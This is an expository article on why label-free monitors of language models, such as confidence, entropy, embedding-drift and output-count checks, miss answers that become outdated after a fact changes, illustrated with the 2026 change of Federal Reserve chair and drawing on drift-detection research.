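# Why monitors of confidence and output statistics miss outdated answers from language models

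## Stale answers and the monitors that run without correct answers

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text collected up to a certain date. When a fact changes after that date, a model keeps giving the old answer, as fluently as before, unless someone retrains it or connects it to a search engine. The companies that run these models seldom have correct answers to check against, so they instead monitor how much probability the model assigns to its own words, how long its answers are, and how often it declines to answer. All of these measures may stay the same when a fact changes.

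In January 2026, the correct answer to "Who chairs the US Federal Reserve?" was Jerome Powell. His term as chair ended on May 15, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Fed kept him on as chair pro tempore until his successor was sworn in. Kevin Warsh took the oath on May 22, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Warsh Sworn in as New Fed Chairman* (2026). According to Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5*, that model's training data end in January 2026 and it was released on June 9, eighteen days after Warsh took the oath. The answer in its training data, "Jerome Powell", had become wrong by the release date without requiring any change inside the model.

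Journalists have caught assistants giving outdated answers. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that when staff at public broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?" in the last days of May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis, who had died in April and been succeeded by Leo XIV. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office. The test doesn't isolate what a model retains from training, because the assistants could also draw on web pages, some of them old, but it gives a fair idea of what a user sees. The assistants declined to answer 17 of 3,113 questions.

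### What makes an answer stale

The definition needs a clock in it. Write $f(q,t)$ for the correct answer to query $q$ at time $t$, and $\tau$ for the training cutoff, the latest date that a model's training data effectively covers. A model's answer $a$ is stale at time $t$ if

$$a = f(q,\tau) \quad\text{and}\quad a \neq f(q,t).$$

A stale answer was correct when the model was trained and is wrong now because the fact has changed. For the Fed question, $\tau$ is January 2026, $t$ is any day after the oath, and $a$ is "Jerome Powell". Even this simple case is ambiguous for the week between May 15 and May 22, when whether the answer is stale depends on whether a chair pro tempore counts as chair.

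A confabulation is a wrong answer that was never correct, and it tends to vary when the user asks again. A model with little training text about a small country's finance ministry may invent one name for the minister today and another tomorrow. But some answers that were never correct do not vary. If the training text repeats a common mistake often enough, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model can return it every time.

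Questions about the past cause a different confusion. The answer to "Who chaired the Federal Reserve in mid-2025?" is Powell today and will still be Powell in 2040, because $f(q,t)$ stays constant once the query fixes its own date. But "Powell" is a stale answer to "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" once someone else holds the post. A reader therefore needs both the question and the date it was asked to tell whether the answer is stale.

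Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used distinctions like these to sort models' answers. They built 3,511 queries from dated lists of office-holders in Wikidata, a public database, and compared the answers of six small models with the lists. They call a name "obsolete-current" if it was right at the cutoff and has since been replaced, which is the stale answer defined above. Their "stale recall" is a different category, in which the fact changed after the cutoff but the model named a person who had already left office before the cutoff. For a model with a January 2026 cutoff, that would be "Janet Yellen", who left the chair in 2018. An answer that matches nobody on the list counts as a confabulation.

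In all six models, confabulations outnumbered obsolete-current answers, by 864 to 165 in Llama-2-7B and by 226 to 19 in Qwen-2.5-7B. These models have 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may show a different mix. When confabulations outnumber stale answers this heavily, a monitor that catches only confabulations will score well on errors overall while missing every stale answer.

Models can also give stale answers to questions that don't explicitly ask for current information. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers required intervention. The model answered from higher, less protective US thresholds and gave no sign of doubt. The European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. Whether the answer is stale depends on where the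 workers are, since the EU limit does not apply in the United States. Still, a filter that looks for words like "now" or "latest" would not flag the query.

### Why operators have no labels

A label is the correct answer to a query. An operator with a steady supply of labels can monitor a model simply by scoring a sample of its answers against them every day, plotting the accuracy, and acting when it falls.

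Correct answers, or labels, can be expensive, late or impossible to get. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021), written about machine learning in general, cites an estimate that checking only 0.5% of an estimated 500 million daily tweets for hate speech would take about 350 crowdworkers and $50,000 every day. Months may pass before a cardholder reports a fraudulent payment, and a fraud model can perform badly all that time without the dashboard showing a problem. Some labels never arrive. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, the bank refuses the loan, and nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

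A question-answering assistant is closer to the bank than to the card company, because no later event shows the operator that "Jerome Powell" was wrong. Somebody has to check an answer about the Fed to label it, whereas a weather forecast can be labeled from the next day's weather. Users are poorly placed to check, since most of them asked because they did not know the answer.

The broadcasters' study gives some idea of how much work and time it takes to check answers. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers to a common set of questions. The assistants produced those answers in late May and early June 2025, and the EBU published the results on October 21, more than four months later. That is a long wait for an accuracy figure on questions such as who holds an office today.

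Practitioners seem to have the same problem. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered complaints from three workshops and 87 papers for NIST, the US standards agency. The barriers they list include a lack of high-quality correct answers and the difficulty of detecting drift. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?"

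### What label-free monitors record

A label-free monitor checks a deployed model using its queries, answers and scores, without access to correct answers. Some of these monitors judge one answer at a time. Others compare a recent window of traffic with a reference window from a period when the system worked well, and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. These monitors fall into four families.

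- Confidence monitors log a number for how sure the model is of each answer, often computed from the probabilities it gave to the words it produced. A low number flags the answer, and a falling average flags the system.
- Entropy monitors log spread. Token entropy is how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words or word pieces; semantic entropy is how widely repeated answers to one question spread over different meanings. A wide spread raises the alarm.
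- Embedding-drift monitors turn every query or answer into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. They raise an alarm when a statistical test finds that the recent vectors have a different distribution from the reference ones.
- Output-statistics monitors log plain counts: the length of answers, the share of refusals, the mix of topics. An alarm follows when a count leaves its usual range, for example when refusals double in a week.

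These measures all take much less work than a review by 22 newsrooms. An operator can compute most of them from logs, though semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers per question, and some commercial interfaces do not expose word probabilities.

### Input shift and concept shift

Monitors of this kind are older than language models, and so is the main distinction for judging them. Let $X$ be the query and $y$ its correct answer. The joint distribution of the two factors into

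$$P(X,y) = P(X)\,P(y \mid X),$$

where $P(X)$ says which queries arrive and how often, and $P(y \mid X)$ says what the correct answer to each one is. An input shift is a change in $P(X)$ while the correct answer to each query stays the same. A concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid X)$, whether or not the queries change.

Cloudera Fast Forward Labs illustrates input shift ("feature drift") and concept shift ("real concept drift") with a clothing shop that recommends items to a customer in the tropics. When the shop hires a new designer, the catalogue changes style, but light clothes still suit the customer and heavy coats still do not, so this input shift is harmless. A concept shift occurs if the customer instead moves to Alaska, because nearly every correct recommendation flips even though the catalogue is the same.

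Warsh's oath is like the Alaska case, because the query "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" has the same wording on May 21 and on May 23 but a different correct answer. In real traffic, a new chair also makes news, so more people ask about the Fed that week, which adds an input shift. But the concept shift makes the answer wrong, and would do so even if traffic had not changed. Cloudera's researchers concluded that nobody can confirm a concept shift with certainty without at least some labels. Without them, an operator can only detect input shifts and guess whether the concept has shifted.

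### AUROC, the usual score for a detector

Researchers do need labels, at least for a test set, to find out whether a monitor works. They usually report AUROC, which here is the chance that the monitor scores a random stale answer above a random answer that is still correct.

Suppose a detector gives two stale answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of one stale and one correct answer, the stale answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector 1.0.

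AUROC does not depend on how rare stale answers are, so a monitor with a respectable AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If 100 of 10,000 answers are stale, a threshold that catches 80 of them and also flags one in ten correct answers produces 80 real alarms and 990 false ones.

### Declared and measured cutoffs

Everything above depends on $\tau$, and developers publish dates that might serve as its value. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both are June 2026 for that model, but listing them separately implies that they could differ.

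A model's knowledge can be older than its declared cutoff suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated a separate cutoff for each source that a model learned from. They fed models dated versions of the same documents and measured perplexity, roughly how improbable a model finds a text. Perplexity begins to climb where the model's coverage of a source is running out, and in many cases that point came well before the declared date. The team traced the gap to old pages in new web crawls and to faults in deduplication, which removes repeated text and so affects which version of a page survives. They could check this properly on Olmo because its training data are public, as Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains. Outsiders cannot verify the method's estimates for closed models. To illustrate the danger, the team describes a person who takes tax advice from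 a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 when its coverage of the tax code ends in 2022.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff date. The release date is a safe upper bound on how recent that knowledge can be, unless the system prompt contains newer facts.

Pęzik and colleagues measured models' knowledge cutoffs from their answers to questions about news. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, then picked by hand 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They also prompted a language model to grade every answer from 0 to 2 against the reference answer. Its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators on 500 questions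 (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A changepoint algorithm then takes the grades in order of event date and marks the dates at which the average drops.

| Model | Developer's declared cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
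| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |

The measurements support Grok-4's declared cutoff date. GPT-OSS-120B's declared date is ten months too late, since its average grade falls from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. The dates the models give when asked, shown in the third column, are less accurate than those on the website. All of them are earlier than the declared dates, by almost three years for GPT-OSS-120B. The two Gemma models have the same declared cutoff but different measured ones.

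The early drops deserve some suspicion. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 may reflect separate training phases. But at least seven models from six companies have their first drop on exactly the same date, February 26, 2023, and six companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. A shared public web crawl or a run of harder questions from that week on might explain the coincidence. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about events that its data do cover. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. The grader, even with the correct answer available, could also give a high mark to the stale answer that George Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", although Foreman died in March of that year.

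Operators cannot rely on a model's declared cutoff to tell which answers are stale. Anthropic now lists June 2026 as the cutoff for all its current Claude models, so Warsh took his oath at most a few weeks before it. Nearly all the training text about the chair of the Federal Reserve will still date from before the oath, so operators would need to test whether a particular model answers "Warsh".

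## The argument that a changed fact leaves these statistics unchanged

A language model with fixed weights runs the same computation for "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" on May 23, 2026 as it did on May 21. Warsh took the oath in between, but that happened outside the model and altered neither its answer nor the probability it gave to that answer. The case against label-free monitors extends this observation from one answer to an operator's whole log. It rests on three premises:

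1. The model is fixed. The operator runs the same weights with the same instructions and settings, and the model has no access to search.
2. The queries keep their distribution. After the fact changes, users ask the same mix of questions in the same proportions as before.
3. The monitor reads only queries, answers and model scores. Scores include anything the operator can compute by running the same model again, such as the extra answers that semantic entropy requires.

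If all three hold, everything the monitor reads has the same distribution before and after the change. Its chance of raising an alarm after the change therefore equals its false-alarm rate, the chance of raising one when nothing has changed.

### The derivation

Let $W=1$ mean that the fact has changed and $W=0$ that it has not. The log $L$ holds, for each of $n$ queries, the query $x_i$, the answer $a_i$ and the scores $s_i$. Because the model is fixed, a single distribution $M(a,s \mid x)$ describes the answers and scores it produces for a given query, including any randomness in how it picks words. Because the queries keep their distribution, $P(x)$ is the same for both values of $W$. So

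$$P(L \mid W) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i)\,M(a_i,s_i \mid x_i).$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $W$. The correct answers do not appear there because they play no part in producing the log. The product treats the queries as independent to keep the formula short, but correlated queries give the same result as long as their joint distribution does not depend on $W$.

The monitor is some function $m(L)$ that equals 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. Therefore

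$$P(m=1 \mid W=1) = \sum_L m(L)\,P(L \mid W=1) = \sum_L m(L)\,P(L \mid W=0) = \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate. Suppose an operator sets the monitor to raise a false alarm on 1% of days. The chance of an alarm on the day the fact changes is also 1%, and the operator will wait 100 days for one on average, just as if nothing had happened. A lower threshold raises both probabilities together. Merging confidence, entropy and embedding drift into one clever monitor doesn't help either, because the merged monitor is still a function of $L$.

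### Two worlds with the same log

The argument also works with two imagined worlds in place of "before" and "after". The worlds are alike until May 22, 2026, when Warsh takes the oath in one of them, while in the other no successor does and Powell stays in the post. In both worlds the same people send the same queries to the same model, and the model's random choices come out the same way. The two logs are therefore identical, but "Jerome Powell" is a stale answer in one world and a correct answer in the other. Any rule that uses only the log to classify the answer as stale or correct must classify it the same way in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

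Bayes' rule gives the consequence for what an operator should believe:

$$\frac{P(W=1 \mid L)}{P(W=0 \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid W=1)}{P(L \mid W=0)} \times \frac{P(W=1)}{P(W=0)} = \frac{P(W=1)}{P(W=0)}.$$

An operator who thought there was a 10% chance that the fact had changed should still think so after reading a million lines of the log.

This version of the argument is also harder to rebut. Real traffic is never steady. Students ask different questions in August than in exam season, and many operators put today's date in the model's instructions, so the input changes every day. These changes break a strict before-and-after comparison, and a monitor may well raise an alarm over them, but they would occur whether or not the fact had changed. The argument requires only that the queries and the model's behaviour not depend on the changed fact, and both can vary a great deal over time without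 depending on it.

### An example with 10,000 queries

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 queries a day and answers 90% of them correctly. Its confidence scores are well calibrated and average 0.90. Of these queries, 200 are about one fact, and the assistant gets 180 of those right. When the fact changes, the 180 correct answers become wrong, and the other 20 stay wrong, assuming none of them matches the new fact.

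| | Day before the change | Day after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 9,000 | 8,820 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on the 200 queries about the fact | 90% | 0% |
| Mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy as estimated from confidence | 90% | 90% |

The two bottom rows stay the same however many facts change, apart from ordinary daily noise. If ten facts of this size change over a year, accuracy falls to 72% while mean confidence stays at 0.90.

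Labels would reveal the change, though a small sample might not make it obvious. With all 10,000 answers labeled, daily accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a drop of 1.8 points is unmistakable. With a random sample of 500 labels, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, and the drop looks like normal daily variation. That sample would contain about nine of the newly wrong answers. A reviewer who read them would probably notice that they all gave the same outdated answer, which a chart of average accuracy does not show.

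### What drift-detection research says about concept shift

Researchers who study data streams worked through this problem years before ChatGPT existed. They usually call input shift "virtual drift" and concept shift "real drift". Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, asked when a change is detectable if labels arrive late. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) reproduces her answer as a table of four cases, here in the terms used above:

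| | Correct answers change | Correct answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Queries change | important and observable | observable |
| Queries stay the same | important and unobservable | no drift |

The bottom-left cell represents the changed fact under the three premises. The top-left cell slightly overstates what a label-free monitor can detect, because the monitor can observe only the change in the queries. It would raise the same alarm in the top-right cell, where every answer is as good as before.

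Žliobaitė detected drift without labels in her experiments by using standard statistical tests to compare a recent window of a classifier's outputs with a reference window. As Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013) summarize in *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, this works only if the change in the inputs is related to the change in the correct answers. If only the correct answers change, the detector misses the change.

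A small experiment in the *Survey* illustrates how late labels delay detection. It used a generated stream of 100,000 examples for a yes-or-no task, and the rule for the correct answer changed abruptly at 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000. A detector that received each label immediately raised alarms right after each change. When labels arrived 10,000 examples late, the alarms were equally late, and accuracy in the meantime fell below 50%, worse than chance. If nobody ever labels an assistant's answers, a detector that relies on those labels can never raise an alarm.

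Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, give the cleanest formal statement. They prove that a stream has no concept shift exactly when

$$Y \perp T \mid X,$$

that is, when the correct answer $Y$ is independent of the time $T$ once the query $X$ is given. For "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" the date does matter, so the independence fails. To test for it, an operator needs observations of $Y$, and a label-free log contains none.

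Labels make the problem solvable in many cases, but not all. A common approach is to track a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it rises, but Hinder and colleagues prove that no detector of this kind works on every stream. For example, suppose a model can only answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything, and the correct answers to four questions are yes, yes, yes and no. The best choice is "yes", which is 75% accurate. If the correct answers become no, yes, yes and yes, two of the four have changed, but "yes" is still the best choice and still 75% accurate. An assistant's accuracy could similarly stay at 90% if one changed fact made 180 correct answers wrong on the same day that another made 180 wrong answers correct.

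The same paper also reports that a universal detector for "unsupervised" drift exists. The two results are compatible because Hinder and colleagues use "unsupervised" both for changes in the queries alone and for changes in the joint distribution of queries and labels, and a detector for the joint distribution has to read labels. Their streaming experiment doesn't test a concept shift on its own. They built each stream from six blocks of 250 examples, and the one concept shift always coincided with an input shift.

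People who run such systems in industry have reached the same view. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express state that without labels they can detect only an input shift or a mixture of input and concept shift. In *Time to Retrain?* (2024), a joint project of Concordia University and Ericsson, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues complain that many methods presented as concept-drift detectors monitor only the inputs, on the assumption that input and concept shifts happen together.

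### Detectors that try to track concept shift without labels

That assumption is often reasonable, and some detectors rely on it. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) presents Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), which counts how many inputs fall in the zone where a classifier is unsure. MD3 is designed to ignore harmless input shifts and raise an alarm only over changes likely to hurt accuracy.

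For a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary and a buffer on either side, the unsure zone is the buffer. The margin density of a set of inputs $X$ is the share that lands in it:

$$MD = \frac{\left|\{x \in X : |w \cdot x + b| \le 1\}\right|}{|X|},$$

where $w$ and $b$ fix the position of the boundary. For other classifiers, Sethi and Kantardzic train many models on different subsets of the input features and count the inputs on which the models' average probabilities for the two classes differ by 0.5 or less. MD3 keeps a running average of this share. When it strays from its reference value by more than a set number of standard deviations (two, in their experiments), the system asks people to label the next batch of inputs. If accuracy on that batch has dropped, the system confirms the drift and retrains the classifier. So only the trigger is label-free.

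MD3 performed well on real data streams. On a standard dataset of Australian electricity prices, a classifier that never updated was right 62.3% of the time, one that retrained on MD3's alarms reached 66.9% or 67.7% depending on the variant, and one given every label reached 68.4%. MD3 needed labels for only 13% of the data. It suits spam filters and intrusion detectors, since an attacker who wants to get past a filter has to send something different.

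Margin density depends only on the inputs and on a decision boundary that stays fixed until someone retrains the classifier. If the correct answers change and the inputs do not, margin density cannot change. It can also miss a drift in which the inputs change a lot. In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's synthetic tests, a drift that affected all the features raised the error rate by 50 percentage points. Margin density changed by 0.05 for one classifier and not at all for the other, because the inputs had moved without entering the region where the classifiers were uncertain. Sethi and Kantardzic regard such drifts as rare in practice. For a language model, the comparable measure is the share of answers with low confidence, and a model that answered "Jerome Powell" with high confidence in April will give the same answer with the same confidence in June.

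Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, use a second model instead. They train the main model, the "teacher", on labeled data, then train a "student" on the same inputs with the teacher's predictions in place of the labels. In deployment, both models predict every new input, and a standard change detector monitors how often they disagree, which can be computed without labels. They hypothesize that drift will disturb the agreement, since the student learned to copy the teacher only on the kind of inputs in the training data. They acknowledge that without labels they can detect only changes in the distribution of the inputs.

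Their results on 19 data streams support this. They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a stream of insect recordings into which researchers had introduced an abrupt change in the input features, a classifier that retrained on STUDD's alarms scored 0.79, the same as one with access to all labels, while one that never updated scored 0.56. On a stream of bicycle rentals, STUDD never raised an alarm and its classifier scored 0.02, against 0.31 with all labels. Two other label-free methods, which compared windows of the classifier's output, also raised no alarms there and scored 0.02. A method that monitored the input features reached 0.33, but only by raising alarms so often that it retrained about as frequently as a fixed schedule would. The inputs were therefore changing while the student's predictions continued to agree with the teacher's.

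An operator could train a small student model on an assistant's answers from April 2026. If a fact then changes but the queries don't, the student and the assistant are guaranteed to keep agreeing. Asked in June who chairs the Federal Reserve, both would still answer "Jerome Powell".

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some operators try to estimate accuracy itself without labels. The simplest method is to average the confidence scores:

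$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence in answer $i$. If the model is calibrated, answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, and the average of the scores equals the expected share of correct answers. A variant uses a threshold. The operator takes a labeled test set, finds the score that 90% of answers exceed if 90% are correct, and from then on reports the share of new answers above that score.

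Both methods can be very useful under input shift. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 daily queries move from a topic on which the assistant is right 95% of the time to one on which it is right 60% of the time. Accuracy falls by 3.5 points, and if the assistant's confidence matches those rates, its mean confidence falls by the same amount. The operator learns the size of the drop in accuracy the same day, without labeling any answers.

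Estimating accuracy from confidence works only if the relation between confidence and correctness is the same in the new traffic as in the test set. Input shift can preserve that relation if the scores are calibrated within each topic. Concept shift breaks it because correctness changes while the scores do not. In the 10,000-query example, the 200 answers about the changed fact keep an average confidence of 0.90 while their accuracy drops to zero. Recalibrating on old labels cannot fix this, because those answers are correct under the old labels.

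### Updates, search and other outside information

The premise that the model is fixed often fails in practice. A provider may replace the model behind an interface without telling the operators who use it, which changes the log. If the new version is only faster or more polite, the log changes in the same way whether or not Warsh took the oath, so an alarm gives no information about the Fed. If the provider trained the new version on text from after the oath, its answer switches from "Powell" to "Warsh". A monitor could detect this switch, but only once the stale answers had stopped.

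With live search, changes in the world can reach the log sooner. The model's output then depends on the query and on the documents $D_t$ that the search returns at time $t$, so $M(a,s \mid x)$ becomes $M(a,s \mid x, D_t)$. When search works, $D_t$ contains the new fact, the answer changes, and the operator can see the change in the log. When search returns an old page, or the model does not search, the log looks the same as if the fact had not changed. Here too, the visible changes mostly accompany answers that are now right. An answer can also combine old and new information, as when Copilot named Francis as pope and gave the date of his death. A monitor that looks for contradictions between an answer and the retrieved pages could flag that error.

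An operator can also let the monitor use sources outside the log: newer documents, a newer model or users' corrections. The derivation implies that such an addition can help only if it would give a different result in the world where Powell stayed on. A second language model that grades the assistant's answers cannot help if its training data end in January 2026, because it would mark "Jerome Powell" correct in both worlds. The same grader could help if its training data ran through the summer.

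Labels pass the test by definition, and a small number may be enough. Pham and colleagues built a detector called CDSeer that, like STUDD, uses a second model, but they train this model, the inspector, on fresh labels. The system groups recent inputs into clusters, experts label a sample of no more than about 1% of them, and the system spreads those labels to similar inputs. If the deployed model's answers then start to differ from the inspector's, the likely reason is that the correct answers have changed. On a private Ericsson dataset, CDSeer's precision (the share of its alarms that were real) was 57.1% better than that of the leading earlier method that uses some labels, and it required 99% fewer labels. Spreading labels seems riskier for questions about facts, however. "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" and "Who chairs the Bank of Japan?" are similar queries, but their answers change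 independently.

It also matters which answers the experts label. To save money, an operator might send only low-confidence answers for review. Krempl and Spiliopoulou show how this can leave a model with an outdated rule. If the correct answers change in a region where the model is confident, nobody requests labels there, so the error is never noticed. They propose drawing some of the sample from all inputs, whatever the model's confidence.

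### What the argument leaves open

This argument shows only that a monitor of these statistics does not respond to a changed fact. The monitor might still score stale answers above correct ones. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 in every answer about geography and 0.70 in every answer about office-holders, and that all the offices then change hands. A detector that flags low confidence now ranks every stale answer above every correct one, for an AUROC of 1.0, but it gave the same scores the day before, when all the answers were right. To find out whether a score responds to change, a researcher has to compare it on the same queries before and after the change, or compare changed facts with unchanged facts of the same kind. The same caution applies to probes of a model's internal activations, since a fixed model's activations for a given query are the same whether or not the fact has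 changed.

The argument also doesn't change the operator's prior odds, which can be informative. In January, anyone could have looked up that Powell's term as chair would end on May 15. A model might have learned this from its training data, and if its instructions included the date, it could become less confident in "Jerome Powell" from May 16 on. That would be sensible and would help a user, but it would also happen if Powell had stayed, so the lower confidence isn't evidence that a new chair was sworn in.

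Finally, exact equality between the alarm rate and the false-alarm rate depends on exact premises. If the queries depend slightly on the changed fact, a bound replaces the equality. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the query distributions in the two worlds, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of queries. Over $n$ independent queries to a fixed model,

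$$\left|P(m=1 \mid W=1) - P(m=1 \mid W=0)\right| \le n\,\varepsilon.$$

If the change affects one query in 100,000, the chance of an alarm over a day of 10,000 queries can rise from 1% to at most 11%. If news of the change adds 50 queries about the Fed to that day's traffic, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.005 and the bound on the increase is about 50, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Whether an alarm goes off then depends on how sensitive the monitor is to 50 extra queries among 10,000.

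## What embedding drift and output statistics respond to

In an embedding monitor, 50 extra questions about the Fed show up as a small rise in one topic's share of the traffic. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe a monitor of this kind that runs on the platform of Fiddler AI, a company that sells monitoring software. It works in five steps:

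1. A fixed embedding model turns every query from a reference window, such as last month's traffic, into a vector.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts these vectors into $k$ clusters, each around a central point, so that queries about similar things tend to fall together. The monitor stores the central points and each cluster's share of the queries.
3. The same embedding model turns each new query into a vector, and the monitor assigns it to the cluster with the nearest central point.
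4. At the end of a new window, often a day, the monitor computes the distance between the new shares and the reference shares.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The distance is usually the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For reference shares $P$, new shares $Q$ and their average $M = (P+Q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},$$

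which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have no cluster in common.

Suppose the reference window is 50% schoolwork, 30% cooking and 20% current affairs, and the new window is 40%, 30% and 30%. The averages are 45%, 30% and 25%. The first sum is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.45) + 0.2\log_2(0.2/0.25) \approx 0.0116$, the second is about 0.0109, and half their total is about 0.011. Either the end of a school term or the start of an election campaign could produce this number.

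### Setting the threshold

Some operators choose a round number as the alarm threshold. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a default of 0.05 for cluster shares but leaves measuring its rates of true and false alarms to future work. Operators can instead estimate how much the divergence varies by chance and set the threshold just above that.

Whether a monitor catches the 50 extra questions depends heavily on its threshold. Suppose an assistant gets 10,000 queries a day, split evenly among ten clusters, one of which covers the Fed. Fifty extra questions in that cluster produce a divergence of about 0.00004, while random variation alone averages about 0.00016. If random variation is the only noise, a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of days would catch the 50 questions about 4% of the time and 150 extra questions about three-quarters of the time. It would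 take about 3,000 extra questions to reach a threshold of 0.05.

More clusters make the monitor more sensitive, up to a point. Gupta and colleagues tried six kinds of embedding on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews, and the gains levelled off between 6 and 10 clusters. They created drift by changing the mix of posts or comments, or used reviews from later years. In *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, Yang tested subtler changes, such as a new writing style or a rearrangement of the vectors that keeps their centre fixed. On the rearrangement, a measure of the shape the vectors form scored an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.782 for the best standard method. All of these tests change the texts rather than the correct answer to an unchanged query, so a high score is no evidence that a monitor can find stale answers.

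### Monitoring the answers

The output-statistics monitor in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), designed for language models that choose among listed options, compares the choices in a window of 50 decisions with their usual frequencies by a chi-square test. The same test works for refusals. If an assistant normally declines 10% of questions, it should decline about 5 in a window of 50. Suppose it declines 11:

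$$\chi^2 = \frac{(11-5)^2}{5} + \frac{(39-45)^2}{45} = 8.0.$$

A single test at the 5% level raises an alarm when its statistic exceeds 3.84. A monitor that repeats the test on successive windows needs a higher threshold, which *SHIFT-JEV* sets by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise an alarm.

### Three days on the same dashboard

The table shows the embedding monitor applied to the assistant, which receives 10,000 queries a day, including 200 about one fact that the assistant usually gets right.

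| | Divergence of cluster shares | Answers that become wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The fact changes, same questions | about 0.0002 (chance) | 180 |
| The fact changes, 1,100 extra questions about the Fed | about 0.011 | 180 or more |
| Topics move, no fact changes | about 0.011 | 0 |

The monitor gives the same reading on the second and third days, and the first looks like any quiet day.

### A fact changes and nobody asks differently

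If people ask "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" as often after the oath as before, the cluster shares and, by the general argument, the answer statistics stay the same. Even an update that corrected the answer might go unnoticed, because "Jerome Powell" and "Kevin Warsh" are both short answers about the same post and would probably fall in the same cluster.

Changes this quiet are fairly common, even among well-known people. In *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, West, Leskovec and Potts (2021) tracked daily mentions of 2,362 people for a year before and a year after their deaths. A death immediately makes some answers outdated, such as the answer to "Is she still alive?" Yet for 28% of these people in the news and 26% on Twitter, the death went largely unnoticed. The study excluded people the media had hardly mentioned before they died, whose deaths presumably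 attract even less attention. Mentions don't directly measure what users ask an assistant, but users seem unlikely to rush to ask about a death that hardly anyone is discussing. A change in a technical rule, like the EU's limit for lead in workers' blood, may be even quieter.

### A fact changes and makes news

Other changes prompt a rush of questions, which is the better objection to the premise that the distribution of queries stays the same. When Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs died in October 2011, the query "steve jobs" went from almost nothing to 15% of all Twitter searches, according to *Fast Data in the Era of Big Data* (2012). Searches for "apple" and "stay foolish", one of his mottos, rose a little later.

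A burst of that size should trip a sensitive embedding monitor but might not trip a crude one. If a new topic takes 15% of the traffic and falls into a cluster that already held 10% of the other traffic, the divergence is about 0.024, less than half the proposed threshold of 0.05.

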